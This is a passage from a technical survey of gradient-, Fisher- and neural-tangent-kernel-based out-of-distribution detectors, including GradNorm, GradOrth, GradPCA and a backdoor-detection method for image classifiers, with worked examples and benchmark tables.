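| CIFAR-10, 200,000 | SVHN | 76 | 67 | 55 | 46 |
| CIFAR-10, 200,000 | CIFAR-100 | 54 | 54 | 52 | 51 |
| CelebA, 4 million | Food-101 | 95 | 93 | 80 | 88 |
| CelebA, 4 million | held-out classes | 72 | 67 | 52 | 63 |
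| ImageNet, 200 million | eight held-out classes, average | 62 | 56 | 53 | not run |

Keeping more directions usually helped, even though it added some noise. The improvement on SVHN, from 67% to 76%, is expected from the three-parameter example, because a score with only three directions treats most familiar directions as unseen. But the extra directions did not help on CIFAR-100, where all four methods were close to chance. They also made little difference on FashionMNIST, where both low-rank methods scored most pictures of clothing as more familiar than the digits.

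Diagonal Laplace reached 94% on the same MNIST network, so the network's gradients contain information about the shift. The method may work here because the border pixels of MNIST digits are almost always black, and the first-layer weights attached to them therefore have almost no gradient on the training data. Diagonal Laplace leaves these weights with nearly full variance and reduces the variance of the others. Clothing often reaches the border, so images of it would get higher uncertainty scores. The low-rank methods reduce the variance in only a few directions, so the overall length of the gradient can determine the ranking.

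Weighting the stored directions by curvature seems to make little difference. Miani and colleagues tested local ensembles, an earlier method that keeps the same directions but doesn't weight them by their eigenvalues. Its AUROC matched low-rank Laplace's on every OOD set except some of the ImageNet classes, where they differed by at most three points. Sharma and colleagues found that the strength of the prior, which sets α, had little effect unless the prior was very tight. The top eigenvalues are so much larger than α that λ/(λ + α) is close to 1 for all of them, so these methods mainly measure how much of a gradient lies outside the stored directions.

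SCOD is also hard to run on classifiers with many classes, because it handles the gradients of all the outputs at once. For a network with 200 million parameters and about a thousand classes, that is roughly 200 billion numbers per image, and Miani and colleagues could not run SCOD on ImageNet.

### Fisher information in generative models

The same kind of weighted length can score inputs to a model without classes or labels. A generative model assigns each input a log-likelihood, and s(x) can stand for the gradient of that log-likelihood with respect to the parameters. Rao's score statistic, introduced in 1948, measures the size of this gradient as

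s(x)ᵀ F⁻¹ s(x)

where F is the model's Fisher information matrix, the average of s(y)s(y)ᵀ over samples y from the model. The inverse reduces the weight of directions in which gradients are usually large. Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, used an approximation of this statistic to address the failure that Nalisnick and colleagues had found, in which a model trained on CIFAR-10 gives higher likelihoods to SVHN.

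The gradient has a theoretical advantage over the likelihood because it does not depend on the coordinates used to describe the data. Dauncey and colleagues re-expressed 20 CIFAR-10 images in terms of hue, saturation and brightness instead of red, green and blue. This shifted their log-likelihoods by between 0.18 and 1.76 bits per dimension, depending on the image. For comparison, the gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN in the original experiment was about 1.1 bits. A change of coordinates adds a term to the log-likelihood that depends on the image but not on the model's parameters, so the term vanishes from the gradient and s(x) stays the same.

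The matrix F is too large to use directly. For a Glow model with 44 million parameters it would occupy about 7,700 terabytes. Dauncey and colleagues looked at small samples of weights from individual layers and found that the diagonal entries of F were on average about five times the size of the others. They therefore replaced each layer's part of F with a multiple of the identity matrix. This reduces the weighted length to one ordinary squared gradient norm per layer:

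fⱼ(x) = ‖∇_{θⱼ} log p(x)‖²

where θⱼ denotes the weights of layer j. For held-out ID data, they fit a normal distribution with mean μⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ to the logarithm of each fⱼ. The OOD score is, up to a constant,

½ Σⱼ (log fⱼ(x) − μⱼ)² / σⱼ²

A layer whose log-norm is three standard deviations above or below its mean adds 4.5 to the score. The norms differ by orders of magnitude between layers, so treating layers separately prevents those with the largest gradients from dominating the score.

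The identity approximation is cruder than one would expect from the factor of five. In a block of 50 weights with ones on the diagonal and 0.2 everywhere else, the largest eigenvalue is 10.8 and all the others are 0.8. The true Fisher length would then reduce one direction by a factor of 13.5 relative to the others, whereas the identity matrix weights all directions equally. Summing over layers also assumes that they are independent, but Dauncey and colleagues found strong correlations between neighbouring layers, which weakened quickly with distance.

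They compared the score with the typicality test, which flags inputs whose likelihood is either much higher or much lower than the average for training data. The figures are AUROC in per cent for single images:

| Training data | OOD data | Glow, typicality | Glow, gradient norms | Diffusion, typicality | Diffusion, gradient norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 86.0 | 87.5 | 90.1 | 55.7 |
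| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 36.8 | 51.6 | 34.1 | 56.6 |
| GTSRB | SVHN | 34.7 | 98.6 | 46.6 | 85.3 |
| ImageNet32 | CIFAR-10 | 41.5 | 43.8 | 41.4 | 47.1 |

GTSRB contains images of traffic signs, and ImageNet32 contains ImageNet pictures reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. Gradient norms did better than typicality on 17 of the 20 dataset pairs with Glow, but on only 10 with diffusion models. For the diffusion models, Dauncey and colleagues used the likelihood of a single denoising step because calculating the full likelihood took about a minute per image.

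Testing five images together raised Glow's AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CelebA from 51.6% to 95.3%, but this requires all five to come from the same source. Dauncey and colleagues also question whether a model trained without labels on one collection of varied natural images should reject another. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet32 have no clear semantic boundary between them, so a low AUROC on that pair partly reflects an ill-defined task.

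### Comparing an input with trusted examples

V(x) is the weighted product of an input's gradient with itself. The same product between the gradients of two different inputs measures whether their outputs rise and fall together as the weights vary. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, ICML, 2026) uses this measure to compare a test input with trusted examples, on which the network is known to behave normally. The aim is to detect outputs that come from abnormal processing inside the network, even if the outputs look plausible. The main test case is the backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a network, such as answering "airplane" whenever a checkerboard patch appears.

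The score starts from the loss ℓ(x; w) at weights w. For a test input without a label, the network's own prediction serves as the label. If the weights w vary randomly around the trained ones, the score is

S(x) = average over trusted z of Corr_w [ℓ(x; w), ℓ(z; w)]

A low score indicates an anomaly. For image classifiers, Lyons Keenan and colleagues often get better results by averaging within each trusted class and taking the highest class average, because a normal image of a dog needs to resemble only other images of dogs.

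In the Gaussian approximation, the covariance behind this correlation is

Cov_w [ℓ(x; w), ℓ(z; w)] ≈ ∇ℓ(x)ᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

where H is the curvature matrix of the loss on the trusted examples, and β and γ control how far the weights may vary. This is the weighted product from V(x), with loss gradients instead of output gradients.

The method starts at the trained weights and takes many small steps, which avoids computing the inverse matrix. Each step combines a move that lowers the loss, a pull back towards the trained weights and random noise. The noise moves the weights furthest in flat directions, where the loss changes little. After each step, the method records the loss on every trusted and test input, and it correlates these records at the end. The steps and the comparison use separate sets of trusted examples. In the image experiments, 2,000 steps took about 0.12 seconds per test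 image on an H100 graphics processor, although about 250 steps worked nearly as well.

Correlation works better than covariance because the loss of an anomalous input often fluctuates strongly, and this can inflate its covariance with almost anything. The ordinary Pearson correlation ignores the size of the fluctuations. Lyons Keenan and colleagues also use the concordance correlation coefficient, which is lower when two records differ in their mean or variance:

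CCC = 2σ₁₂ / [σ₁² + σ₂² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²]

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the means of the two records, σ₁² and σ₂² their variances, and σ₁₂ their covariance. If two records have the same mean and are perfectly correlated, but one has three times the standard deviation of the other, the Pearson correlation is 1 and the CCC is 0.6.

The CCC version averaged a defence effectiveness rating of 0.93 across 25 combinations of attack and image dataset, compared with 0.83 for the best competing defence. The rating runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a defence blocks more attacks and loses less accuracy.

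### Flat directions and ordinary OOD inputs

Lyons Keenan and colleagues attribute this result to the attacker's wish to keep the network accurate on normal inputs. Changing the weights in sharp directions would damage that accuracy, so the backdoor should occupy flat directions, while normal inputs depend mainly on sharp ones. If the gradients of backdoored and trusted inputs have no directions in common, their weighted product is zero.

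Disjoint gradients like these have a product of zero even without weighting. The weighting matters when gradients overlap, but it can also do harm there. With the weights 0.1, 0.5 and 1 from the three-parameter example, a trusted gradient (3, 0, 1) and a test gradient (3, 0, −1) have an ordinary cosine of 0.8. Their weighted product is 0.1 · 9 − 1 = −0.1, which gives a correlation of about −0.05. The two inputs look unrelated because they differ in a flat direction, even though they agree in a sharp one.

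A small experiment supports the argument about backdoors. In a network with about 12,500 parameters trained on reduced MNIST digits, 208 directions contained 90% of the squared gradient length of normal inputs, while for backdoored inputs it took 1,605. Lyons Keenan and colleagues also derived a quantity that must exceed 1 for detection to succeed, under the favourable assumption that gradients never point in opposite directions. It came to 1.15, only slightly above the threshold. They caution that the Gaussian approximation is not strictly valid for neural networks and that larger models may behave differently.

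The reason for expecting flat directions does not apply to ordinary OOD inputs. Nobody has trained the network to respond to them separately, and nothing forces their gradients to avoid sharp directions. As with FSSD, a wolf that shares a husky's features could pass as a dog, because its loss would rise and fall with that of the trusted dogs. An OOD input whose gradient is at right angles to all training gradients lies in flat directions by the definition of the curvature matrix. The small experiment measured gradients only for normal and backdoored inputs, so it does not show whether real OOD inputs have such gradients.

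The OOD experiment also uses a different quantity. Since OOD inputs often receive less decisive predictions, Lyons Keenan and colleagues replaced the loss with the KL divergence between the predicted probabilities at the trained weights and at the varied ones. This divergence is zero at the trained weights and cannot be negative, so its gradient there is zero and the covariance formula above also gives zero. The next term in the Gaussian approximation depends on curvature instead. For a single logit, it is proportional to

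[g(x)ᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ g(z)]²

Similarity between gradients still matters, but opposite gradients now count as similar. The CCC also compares the two inputs' average divergences, each of which is essentially SCOD's score for that input. A good result would therefore not show that the flat-direction argument is correct.

The test used the OpenOOD benchmark. UMAP, in the second row, is a technique for placing inputs on a map according to their correlations, with the distance to the nearest trusted examples as the score. The figures are AUROC in per cent:

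| Method | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-10, far-OOD | CIFAR-100, near-OOD | CIFAR-100, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional attribution, CCC | 86.5 | 90.4 | 79.7 | 81.1 |
| Functional attribution, UMAP | 85.2 | 93.9 | 76.9 | 86.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 | 89.7 | 58.7 | 69.4 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 90.6 | 93.0 | 80.2 | 82.4 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 80.9 | 79.8 |
| MSP | 88.0 | 90.7 | 80.3 | 77.8 |

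Lyons Keenan and colleagues call their evidence on OOD inputs preliminary. The CCC version did worse than the nearest-neighbour detector in every column and worse than MSP in all but the last, and it needs thousands of evaluations per image. The UMAP version had the best far-OOD results, but it needs all the test inputs at once. OOD images from the same dataset can then form their own group on the map, which makes them easier to recognize than if they arrived one at a time among normal inputs.

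## Gradient length and what it adds to activations

The scores based on curvature compare a test input's gradient with the gradients of training or trusted examples. GradNorm makes no such comparison and uses only the length of the test input's own gradient. Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, proposed it as a way to use gradients directly, which earlier detectors had rarely done. (This is a different group from the one behind FSSD.)

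### A gradient norm without a backward pass

Let p be the softmax output for an input and u the uniform distribution, which gives each of the K classes a probability of 1/K. GradNorm's loss is the KL divergence between them:

D(u‖p) = −log K − (1/K) Σ_c log p_c

GradNorm uses a loss that is zero for a uniform prediction and grows as the prediction concentrates on a few classes. The loss needs no label, so it can be computed for any test input. GradNorm backpropagates it to the last layer's weights and takes the L1 norm of the gradient, the sum of the absolute values of its entries.

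The last layer computes the logits f = Wh + b from the activations h. The derivative of the loss with respect to logit f_c is p_c − 1/K. The weight W_ci multiplies activation h_i on its way to that logit, so the derivative with respect to the weight is (p_c − 1/K) h_i. Adding up the absolute values gives

S(x) = Σ_c Σ_i |p_c − 1/K| · |h_i| = ‖h‖₁ · ‖p − u‖₁

Both factors are available after an ordinary forward pass, so the score needs no backpropagation.

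If a classifier has four classes and p = (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), the entries of p − u are 0.72, −0.24, −0.24 and −0.24, and their absolute values add up to 1.44. With an activation norm of 20, the score is 28.8. If p = (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), the absolute values add up to 0.30, and an activation norm of 12 gives a score of 3.6. GradNorm would flag the second input because low scores indicate OOD inputs.

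In both cases only the predicted class has a probability above 1/K. Since the entries of p − u sum to zero, the second factor is then exactly 2(p_max − 1/K). GradNorm therefore ranks these inputs by the product of MSP − 1/K and the length of the activations. With a thousand classes, several probabilities can exceed 1/K at once, so the match with MSP is looser.

### Why long gradients look familiar

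A large variance V(x) suggests an OOD input, whereas a large GradNorm score suggests an ID input. Much of the difference comes from GradNorm's loss, which uses a uniform target. A confident prediction is far from uniform, so it produces a large gradient. If the target is the predicted class instead, the L1 norm of the gradient becomes 2‖h‖₁(1 − p_max), and the familiar input above has the smaller norm, 1.2 compared with 14.4 for the other input.

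Huang and colleagues tried using the predicted class as the target on ImageNet and found that ID gradients were indeed shorter, but the ID and OOD lengths overlapped heavily. On SUN, a collection of scenes, they report an FPR95 of about 94%, compared with 46% for GradNorm. Random ranking would give about 95%. One possible reason, based on the formula, is that ID inputs tend to have both longer activations and more confident predictions. Both raise GradNorm's score, but they push the score in opposite directions when the target is the predicted class.

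Longer activations can move V(x) and GradNorm's score in opposite directions on the question of how familiar an input looks. If V(x) uses only the last-layer weights of one logit, the gradient feature is h. Stretching h from length 12 to length 20 without changing its direction then multiplies V(x) by about 2.8, which makes the input look less familiar. At a fixed p, the same change multiplies GradNorm's score by 1.7, which makes the input look more familiar. GradNorm relies on classifiers usually giving ID inputs longer activations. The kernel formulas don't guarantee this, and Müller and Hein found pretrained models in which the OOD activations are longer.

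### What the kernel contains beyond the last layer

GradNorm uses the gradient of a loss, which can be written in terms of the output gradients that make up the NTK. If φ_c(x) is the gradient of logit c, the loss gradient is Σ_c (p_c − 1/K) φ_c(x). Its squared Euclidean length is a weighted sum of kernel values between the input and itself, and GradNorm doesn't compare the input with any training example.

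When the kernel includes only the last layer's weights, its value between two inputs for a single logit is h(x) · h(x′), the inner product of their activations. Between different logits, it is zero. The last-layer kernel therefore measures the same similarity as a detector that uses activations.

Earlier layers can add something. Let a be the input to an earlier fully connected layer, and let δ be the derivative of the output with respect to that layer's sums before the nonlinearity. The gradient for the layer's weights consists of all products of an entry of δ with an entry of a, and the layer contributes

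(a(x) · a(x′)) · (δ(x) · δ(x′))

to the kernel. In general, neither a nor δ can be recovered from the final activations and probabilities.

A network with one hidden unit shows how this could help. Let h = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) and f = v·h, with w₁ = w₂ = 1 and v = 2. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give h = 1 and f = 2, so no score computed from the last activation and the output can separate them. Their gradients with respect to (w₁, w₂, v) are (2, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 1), which have a cosine of 0.2. Gradients from earlier layers could therefore help with feature collapse. But both gradients have length √5, so a detector would have to use their directions to separate these inputs.

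### The ImageNet results of 2021

Huang and colleagues tested GradNorm on a ResNetv2-101 trained on ImageNet, with four OOD sets: plants and animals from iNaturalist, scenes from SUN and Places, and textures. The table gives averages in per cent, including several variants of the score:

| Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 77.0 | 79.3 |
| ODIN | 73.0 | 82.6 |
| Energy | 71.0 | 82.7 |
| Mahalanobis | 81.7 | 62.0 |
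| GradNorm, last layer | 54.7 | 86.3 |
| GradNorm, all layers | 69.4 | 81.1 |
| GradNorm, first block of layers | 73.5 | 76.4 |
| GradNorm, last layer, Euclidean length | 76.8 | 79.0 |
| Activation factor ‖h‖₁ alone | 71.0 | 74.7 |
| Output factor ‖p − u‖₁ alone | 73.2 | 81.7 |

At the time this was a large improvement over the other detectors. Neither factor alone comes close to the product, so the gain comes from combining them. Earlier layers made the score worse, even though their gradients contain more information. The Euclidean length, the version most closely related to the kernel, also did much worse than the L1 norm.

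A test that varies the softmax temperature confirms the factorization. At a temperature of 1/16, almost every prediction puts all its probability on one class, so the output factor is nearly the same for every input. GradNorm's AUROC then falls to 74.7%, the same as for the activation factor alone.

GradNorm was not the best method in every test. For a CIFAR-10 network tested on Places365, it reached an AUROC of 85.2%, against 90.6% for Energy. It also got worse as networks widened. When Huang and colleagues tripled a network's width without changing its depth, AUROC on the ImageNet benchmark dropped from 84.6% to 78.9%.

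### Do the gradients matter?

In *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022) accept that GradNorm performs well but dispute that gradients are the reason. They challenge Lee and AlRegib's explanation for an earlier detector, which was that a novel input should require large changes to a trained network because the network has not learned the necessary features. Lee and AlRegib therefore expected OOD inputs to have longer gradients, whereas Huang and colleagues expected shorter ones, although both groups computed the gradients from a loss that compares the prediction with a uniform one.

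Igoe and colleagues compared seven gradient scores on the six ordered pairs of MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. One of them, ExGrad, averages the gradient lengths for all possible labels, weighting each label by its predicted probability. In the last layer it also reduces to a product, 2‖h‖₁ Σ_c p_c(1 − p_c). The average AUROCs were:

| Score | Last layer | All layers | Output factor alone |
|---|---|---|---|
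| GradNorm | 90.6 | 89.2 | 93.5 |
| ExGrad | 92.5 | 92.6 | 93.3 |

The output factors did slightly better without the activation norm, and ordinary MSP reached 93.2%. These differences are smaller than the variation between dataset pairs, about five to nine points. The table therefore shows that the gradients were unnecessary here, but not that they were harmful.

One of the seven scores is the length of the gradient averaged over labels, with each label weighted by its predicted probability. This average is mathematically zero for every input because the probabilities sum to one. The score's reported AUROC of 73% to 74% must therefore come from rounding errors or from code that doesn't match the formula.

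On ImageNet, using the same network design and OOD sets as Huang and colleagues, Igoe and colleagues found that the activations did improve detection. Multiplying the negative energy by ‖h‖₁ raised its average AUROC from 82.7% to 87.9%, compared with 86.4% for GradNorm. The product also beat GradNorm on each of the four OOD sets. Replacing the L1 norm of h with an L0.3 norm gave 91.7%, but they chose that norm using the test sets and acknowledge that the comparison is not fair.

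They also directly tested the explanation that the detectors succeed because of good features. Fitting a uniform target at a single input does not require good features, because the network can change its outputs at all other inputs. They therefore added the gradients of one training example per class before taking the length. If the explanation were right, gradients from all layers should then have done better than those from the last layer, but the AUROC was 78.7% for all layers and 92.5% for the last layer. This counts against the explanation, although the score is still a single length and would miss a difference in direction like the one in the toy network.

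The critique is conclusive for GradNorm's last-layer score, because that score is a function of activations and outputs. It does not settle whether gradients in general add information beyond these, and Igoe and colleagues allow that gradients may contain useful information that earlier methods did not exploit.

### Direction within the last layer

Behpour, Doan and colleagues (2023), in *GradOrth*, argue that the full gradient in GradNorm's score may be noisy, so they measure only how much of it lies in directions that matter for ID data. Their method has four steps:

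1. It collects the last-layer activations of a small random sample of ID images, ten per class for ImageNet.
2. A singular value decomposition finds the main directions of these activations. The method keeps the smallest number of directions that contains 97% of their total squared length.
3. For a test input, it computes the last-layer gradient of the loss.
4. It projects the gradient onto the stored directions and uses the length of the projection as the score. A low score indicates an OOD input.

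The last-layer gradient is again a product, this time of the activations h and an error vector e, the difference between p and the target of the loss. The projection acts only on h. Writing P for the projection onto the stored directions, the score is therefore

S(x) = ‖e‖ · ‖Ph‖

and GradOrth does not need a backward pass either.

Suppose the ID activations vary only along the first two of three axes. A familiar input with h = (3, 4, 0) and an unfamiliar one with h = (0, 3, 4) have the same length, so GradNorm cannot separate them if they also have the same p. GradOrth can, because their projections onto the first two axes have lengths 5 and 3. Its improvement over GradNorm comes from the direction of the activations, which a detector could use without gradients.

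Behpour and colleagues report that GradOrth lowered FPR95 by 2.7 to 8.1 points compared with strong baselines. They also tried other layers and found that the last one worked best. An early layer's gradient would have included information that h lacks, so this ablation does not support the idea that such information helps.

### Direction across all layers

Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Low-Dimensional Gradient Helps Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use the gradient of every parameter. Since a test input has no label, they average the gradients of the logits, weighted by the predicted probabilities:

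g(x) = Σ_c p_c φ_c(x)

Apart from its sign, this is the gradient of the energy score. The method subtracts the average training gradient and rescales each parameter's entry. For a ResNet-18, the result has 11.2 million entries, and the method compresses it by projecting it onto a small set of directions. One option is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the training gradients vary most. Another option, which takes less computation, uses the average gradient of each class. GradPCA also builds on this idea.

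The projection can have few dimensions because the eigenvalues of a trained network's NTK matrix fall off quickly. Wu and colleagues found that, on CIFAR-10, the part of the gradient outside 200 PCA directions had 8% of the full gradient's length for ID test inputs and 87% for OOD inputs from SVHN. They then applied existing detectors to the compressed gradients. With k-nearest neighbours, this amounts to comparing inputs by a projected, normalized version of the trained network's kernel, which takes earlier layers into account.

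They also report that projection reduced the average distance between an ID test gradient and its nearest training gradient from 1.32 to 0.49, with gradients scaled to length one. This does not fit the 8% figure. If the projection keeps more than 99% of the squared length of ID gradients, it should barely change the distances between them. At least one of the measurements must have used a different normalization from the one described.

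The clearest comparison with activations uses k-nearest neighbours on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with averages over four OOD sets in per cent:

| Representation | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 27.6 | 95.8 |
| Gradients, 200 PCA directions | 21.6 | 96.3 |
| Gradients, 10 PCA directions | 36.1 | 94.9 |
| Gradients, 10 class averages | 39.1 | 94.6 |
| Activations and 200-direction gradients combined | 20.2 | 96.8 |

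Gradients beat activations only with 200 directions. Adding the two scores helped a little more, which suggests that their errors differ somewhat. On near-OOD data, gradients raised AUROC by about one point on CIFAR-100 and 0.3 points on Tiny ImageNet.

These gains require a lot of computation. Finding 200 PCA directions took 14 hours on four graphics cards, compared with about 20 seconds for the class averages. Scoring one image took 687 milliseconds, nearly all of it for the backward pass.

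On ImageNet, Wu and colleagues used the class averages. Their best ResNet-50 results came with ReAct, a method that clips unusually large values before computing the energy. The table compares ReAct on activations and on compressed gradients, again in per cent. The second row leaves out Places and averages the three remaining OOD sets:

| Network | FPR95, activations | FPR95, gradients | AUROC, activations | AUROC, gradients |
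|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 30.7 | 23.0 | 93.3 | 95.5 |
| ResNet-50, without Places | 29.8 | 30.7 | 93.8 | 93.9 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 50.1 | 45.5 | 88.8 | 90.2 |
| DenseNet-121 | 43.5 | 40.7 | 90.3 | 91.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.3 | 23.8 | 92.0 | 95.7 |

The improvement on ResNet-50 depends entirely on Places, where the gradient version had an FPR95 of zero. On the other three networks, the same method accepted between 37% and 57% of the Places images. Wu and colleagues take the result as evidence of a large difference in gradient space, which they illustrate with one image from each dataset. The zero could also come from a fault in the experiment, since it appears on only one network.

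The gradients still did better on the other three networks, most clearly on the vision transformer ViT-B/16. But to apply ReAct to gradients, Wu and colleagues train a new linear classifier on them using 50,000 labelled training images, whereas the activation version keeps the original classifier. Training the same kind of classifier on compressed activations would have shown how much of the gain comes from this extra step.

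The k-nearest-neighbour detector doesn't need the extra classifier, but its ImageNet results are hard to interpret. On MobileNet-v2 and DenseNet-121, the activation version performed at about chance, so the gradient version's better results there are weak evidence for using gradients. On ViT-B/16, gradients and activations had almost equal AUROCs, at 84.5% and 84.1%.

### Gradients with respect to activations

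Two further detectors differentiate with respect to activations instead of parameters, so they do not use the NTK. *GAIA* (2023) computes the derivatives of the class outputs with respect to the network's feature maps. It measures how abnormal these derivatives are and combines the measurements into one matrix norm. The average FPR95 of GAIA-Z, one of its two versions, ranged from 3% to 39% across four test settings.

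*Gradient Short-Circuit* (Gu, Qiao and Li, 2025) uses such a gradient to change the activations. It zeroes the 5% of activations to which the predicted class's logit is most sensitive, then computes the energy from the resulting logits. The method assumes that an OOD input's high confidence comes from a few activations. Suppose the weights of the predicted class are (4, 1, 1, 1). An OOD input with activations (3, 0, 0, 0) and an ID input with activations (1.5, 2, 2, 2) both have a logit of 12. Zeroing the first activation reduces these logits to 0 and 6.

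The method estimates the new logits with a first-order Taylor expansion to avoid a second forward pass. In the convolutional networks that Gu and colleagues tested, it acts on the activations just before the final linear layer. The gradient there is the weight vector of the predicted class, so the method zeroes the same activations for every image assigned to that class. The expansion is exact because the layer is linear, and the method could look up the weights instead of running a backward pass.

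For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, Gu and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 23.2%, compared with 28.3% for the best competing method. In their ablation, zeroing the activations worked better than shifting them slightly or removing their component along the gradient. Their ImageNet comparison is less reliable because six of the competing methods have the same results to two decimal places for both MobileNetV2 and ResNet-50.

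## Detection by the subspace of class gradients

Wu and colleagues saved computation by replacing the main directions of the training gradients with one average gradient per class. This makes sense if the gradients within each class point in roughly the same direction, as we would expect from NTK alignment. Seleznova and colleagues presented GradPCA at ICLR in 2026 and describe it as the first OOD detector designed to exploit NTK alignment.

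### A kernel with one block per class

NTK alignment appears early in training. The large values in the kernel matrix then belong to pairs of training images from the same class, and they form square blocks along the diagonal if the rows and columns are sorted by class. As a result, a gradient step on one picture of a dog mainly changes the network's output for other pictures of dogs, a property known as local elasticity.

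*Neural (Tangent Kernel) Collapse* (2023), an earlier paper led by Seleznova, models the aligned kernel with only three values: one for an image with itself, one for two images of the same class and one for two images of different classes. Suppose these values are 1, 0.8 and 0.1, and there are ten classes with twelve images each. The 120 eigenvalues of the kernel matrix are then:

| Eigenvalue | Number of directions | What varies along them |
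|---|---|---|
| 20.6 | 1 | nothing (the part that all images share) |
| 8.6 | 9 | the class |
| 0.2 | 110 | the individual image |

The eigenvalues add up to 120, the total squared length of the gradients. The ten largest account for 98, or 82%, so the gradients lie near a subspace with as many dimensions as there are classes. The other 18% is spread thinly over 110 directions. More images per class would increase the large eigenvalues, but about a fifth of the squared length would remain outside the ten directions.

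Alignment resembles neural collapse, in which the last-layer activations of each class converge to a single point and these points spread out symmetrically. *Neural (Tangent Kernel) Collapse* found that networks with a block-structured kernel do not always reach neural collapse, and concluded that alignment is more widespread. This is a reason to look for class structure in gradients rather than activations.

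The direct evidence comes mostly from small classifiers. Seleznova and colleagues show the blocks in a ResNet20 trained on MNIST and in a DenseNet40 and a VGG11 trained on CIFAR-10. Their figures use twelve training images per class, so they do not show whether the gradients of new ID images fall into the same blocks. The paper also cites several earlier studies that found alignment in other architectures.

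Larger kernels require a lot of computation. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) used only about 2,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes for most of its experiments because GPU memory was limited. It also fine-tuned a small BERT language model on 1,024 film reviews.

Researchers have also studied the empirical NTK in generative language models. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025) proposes using the kernel to identify features in a network. In *The Global Empirical NTK*, Hazelden, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) define a related kernel for a network's internal states instead of its outputs. They show that it factors into one part for the direct effect of the parameters on the states and another for the effect of the states on each other, and they checked this on Pythia language models with up to 410 million parameters. The factorization holds whether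 or not the kernel has blocks, so it does not show that a language model's gradients group by class. It also isn't obvious what the classes would be, since a model that predicts the next word has tens of thousands of possible outputs.

### The algorithm

Let g(x) be the gradient of a single number computed from the network's outputs. Principal component analysis of the training gradients requires the eigenvectors of a matrix with one row per parameter. The kernel matrix has the same nonzero eigenvalues but one row per training image, which is still too many. GradPCA treats every gradient as if it were equal to its class mean, and this reduces the problem to one row per class:

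1. It averages the training gradients of each class, which gives the class means g¹, …, g^C, and computes the global mean ḡ.
2. It subtracts ḡ from every class mean and puts the results side by side as the columns of a matrix G.
3. It finds the eigenvalues μₖ and unit eigenvectors vₖ of the small matrix GᵀG, which has C rows and C columns.
4. It turns each eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue into a direction in parameter space, uₖ = Gvₖ/√μₖ. It keeps the directions with the largest eigenvalues, as many as it takes to reach 99% of their total.
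5. For a test input, it computes the gradient, subtracts ḡ and projects the result onto the stored directions.

Step 4 works because GGᵀ(Gvₖ) = G(GᵀGvₖ) = μₖGvₖ, so Gvₖ is an eigenvector of the large matrix GGᵀ, which the algorithm never has to form. With 𝒫 for the projection, the score is

s(x) = ‖𝒫(g(x) − ḡ)‖ / ‖g(x) − ḡ‖

This is the cosine of the angle between the centred gradient and the subspace. It is 1 for a gradient in the subspace and 0 for one at right angles to it. GradPCA flags an input if its score is below a threshold. Unlike GradNorm or the posterior variance, the score depends only on the direction of the centred gradient.

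When the classes are the same size, the centred class means sum to zero, so they span at most C − 1 dimensions. For CIFAR-10, GradPCA typically keeps all nine directions. For ImageNet, the 99% rule kept 568 of a possible 999 in one network and 432 in another.

Seleznova and colleagues criticise Wu and colleagues for treating the class means as principal directions, although the means are generally neither orthogonal nor eigenvectors. However, the centred class means span the same subspace as their principal components. If GradPCA keeps all the components, it therefore projects onto the span of the class means, and its distinguishing feature is that it uses the angle as a score.

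### A worked example

Take a network with three parameters and two classes, with class means (3, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0). The global mean is (2, 2, 0), and the centred means are (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0). The small matrix is

GᵀG = [[2, −2], [−2, 2]]

Its eigenvalues are 4 and 0. The eigenvector for 4 is (1, −1)/√2, which step 4 turns into the direction u = (1, −1, 0)/√2. The subspace is a line, and the score measures how closely a centred gradient follows it:

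| Test gradient | After centring | Length along u | Full length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 0.2) | (1, −1, 0.2) | 1.414 | 1.428 | 0.99 |
| (2.2, 2.1, 1) | (0.2, 0.1, 1) | 0.071 | 1.025 | 0.07 |
| (4, 0, 0) | (2, −2, 0) | 2.828 | 2.828 | 1 |
| (2.05, 1.95, 0.2) | (0.05, −0.05, 0.2) | 0.071 | 0.212 | 0.33 |

With a threshold of 0.9, the detector accepts the first gradient, which is close to a class mean, and flags the second, which points mostly in a direction outside the span of the class means.

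If an OOD input has the gradient (4, 0, 0), GradPCA misses it. After centring, this gradient has the same direction as the first class mean, so it gets the highest possible score even though it is twice as long. A detector based on the distance to the nearest class mean could flag it.

The detector can also make the opposite error and, like FSSD, mistake an ambiguous image for an unfamiliar one. The last gradient, which might belong to an ordinary image on the border between the classes, deviates from the subspace by 0.2, as much as the first gradient does. But it scores only 0.33 because it is so close to the global mean that the deviation makes up most of its length.

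### Which output and which parameters

A classifier has one gradient per logit, so GradPCA has to reduce the logits to a single number. In a remark, the paper describes the default reduction as the largest logit, but it describes it as the average when reporting the experiments and as the sum in the implementation appendix. The average and the sum give the same score because they differ by a constant factor that cancels in the ratio, but the largest logit gives a different detector.

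By default, GradPCA also uses only the parameters of what Seleznova and colleagues call the last hidden layer. These are the weights of the final linear layer, as the memory figures confirm, and the appendix calls them the classifier parameters. A ResNetV2-50 feeds 2,048 activations into that layer, which therefore has 204,800 weights for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Storing one mean per class at four bytes per number takes 78 MB, which matches the reported figure.

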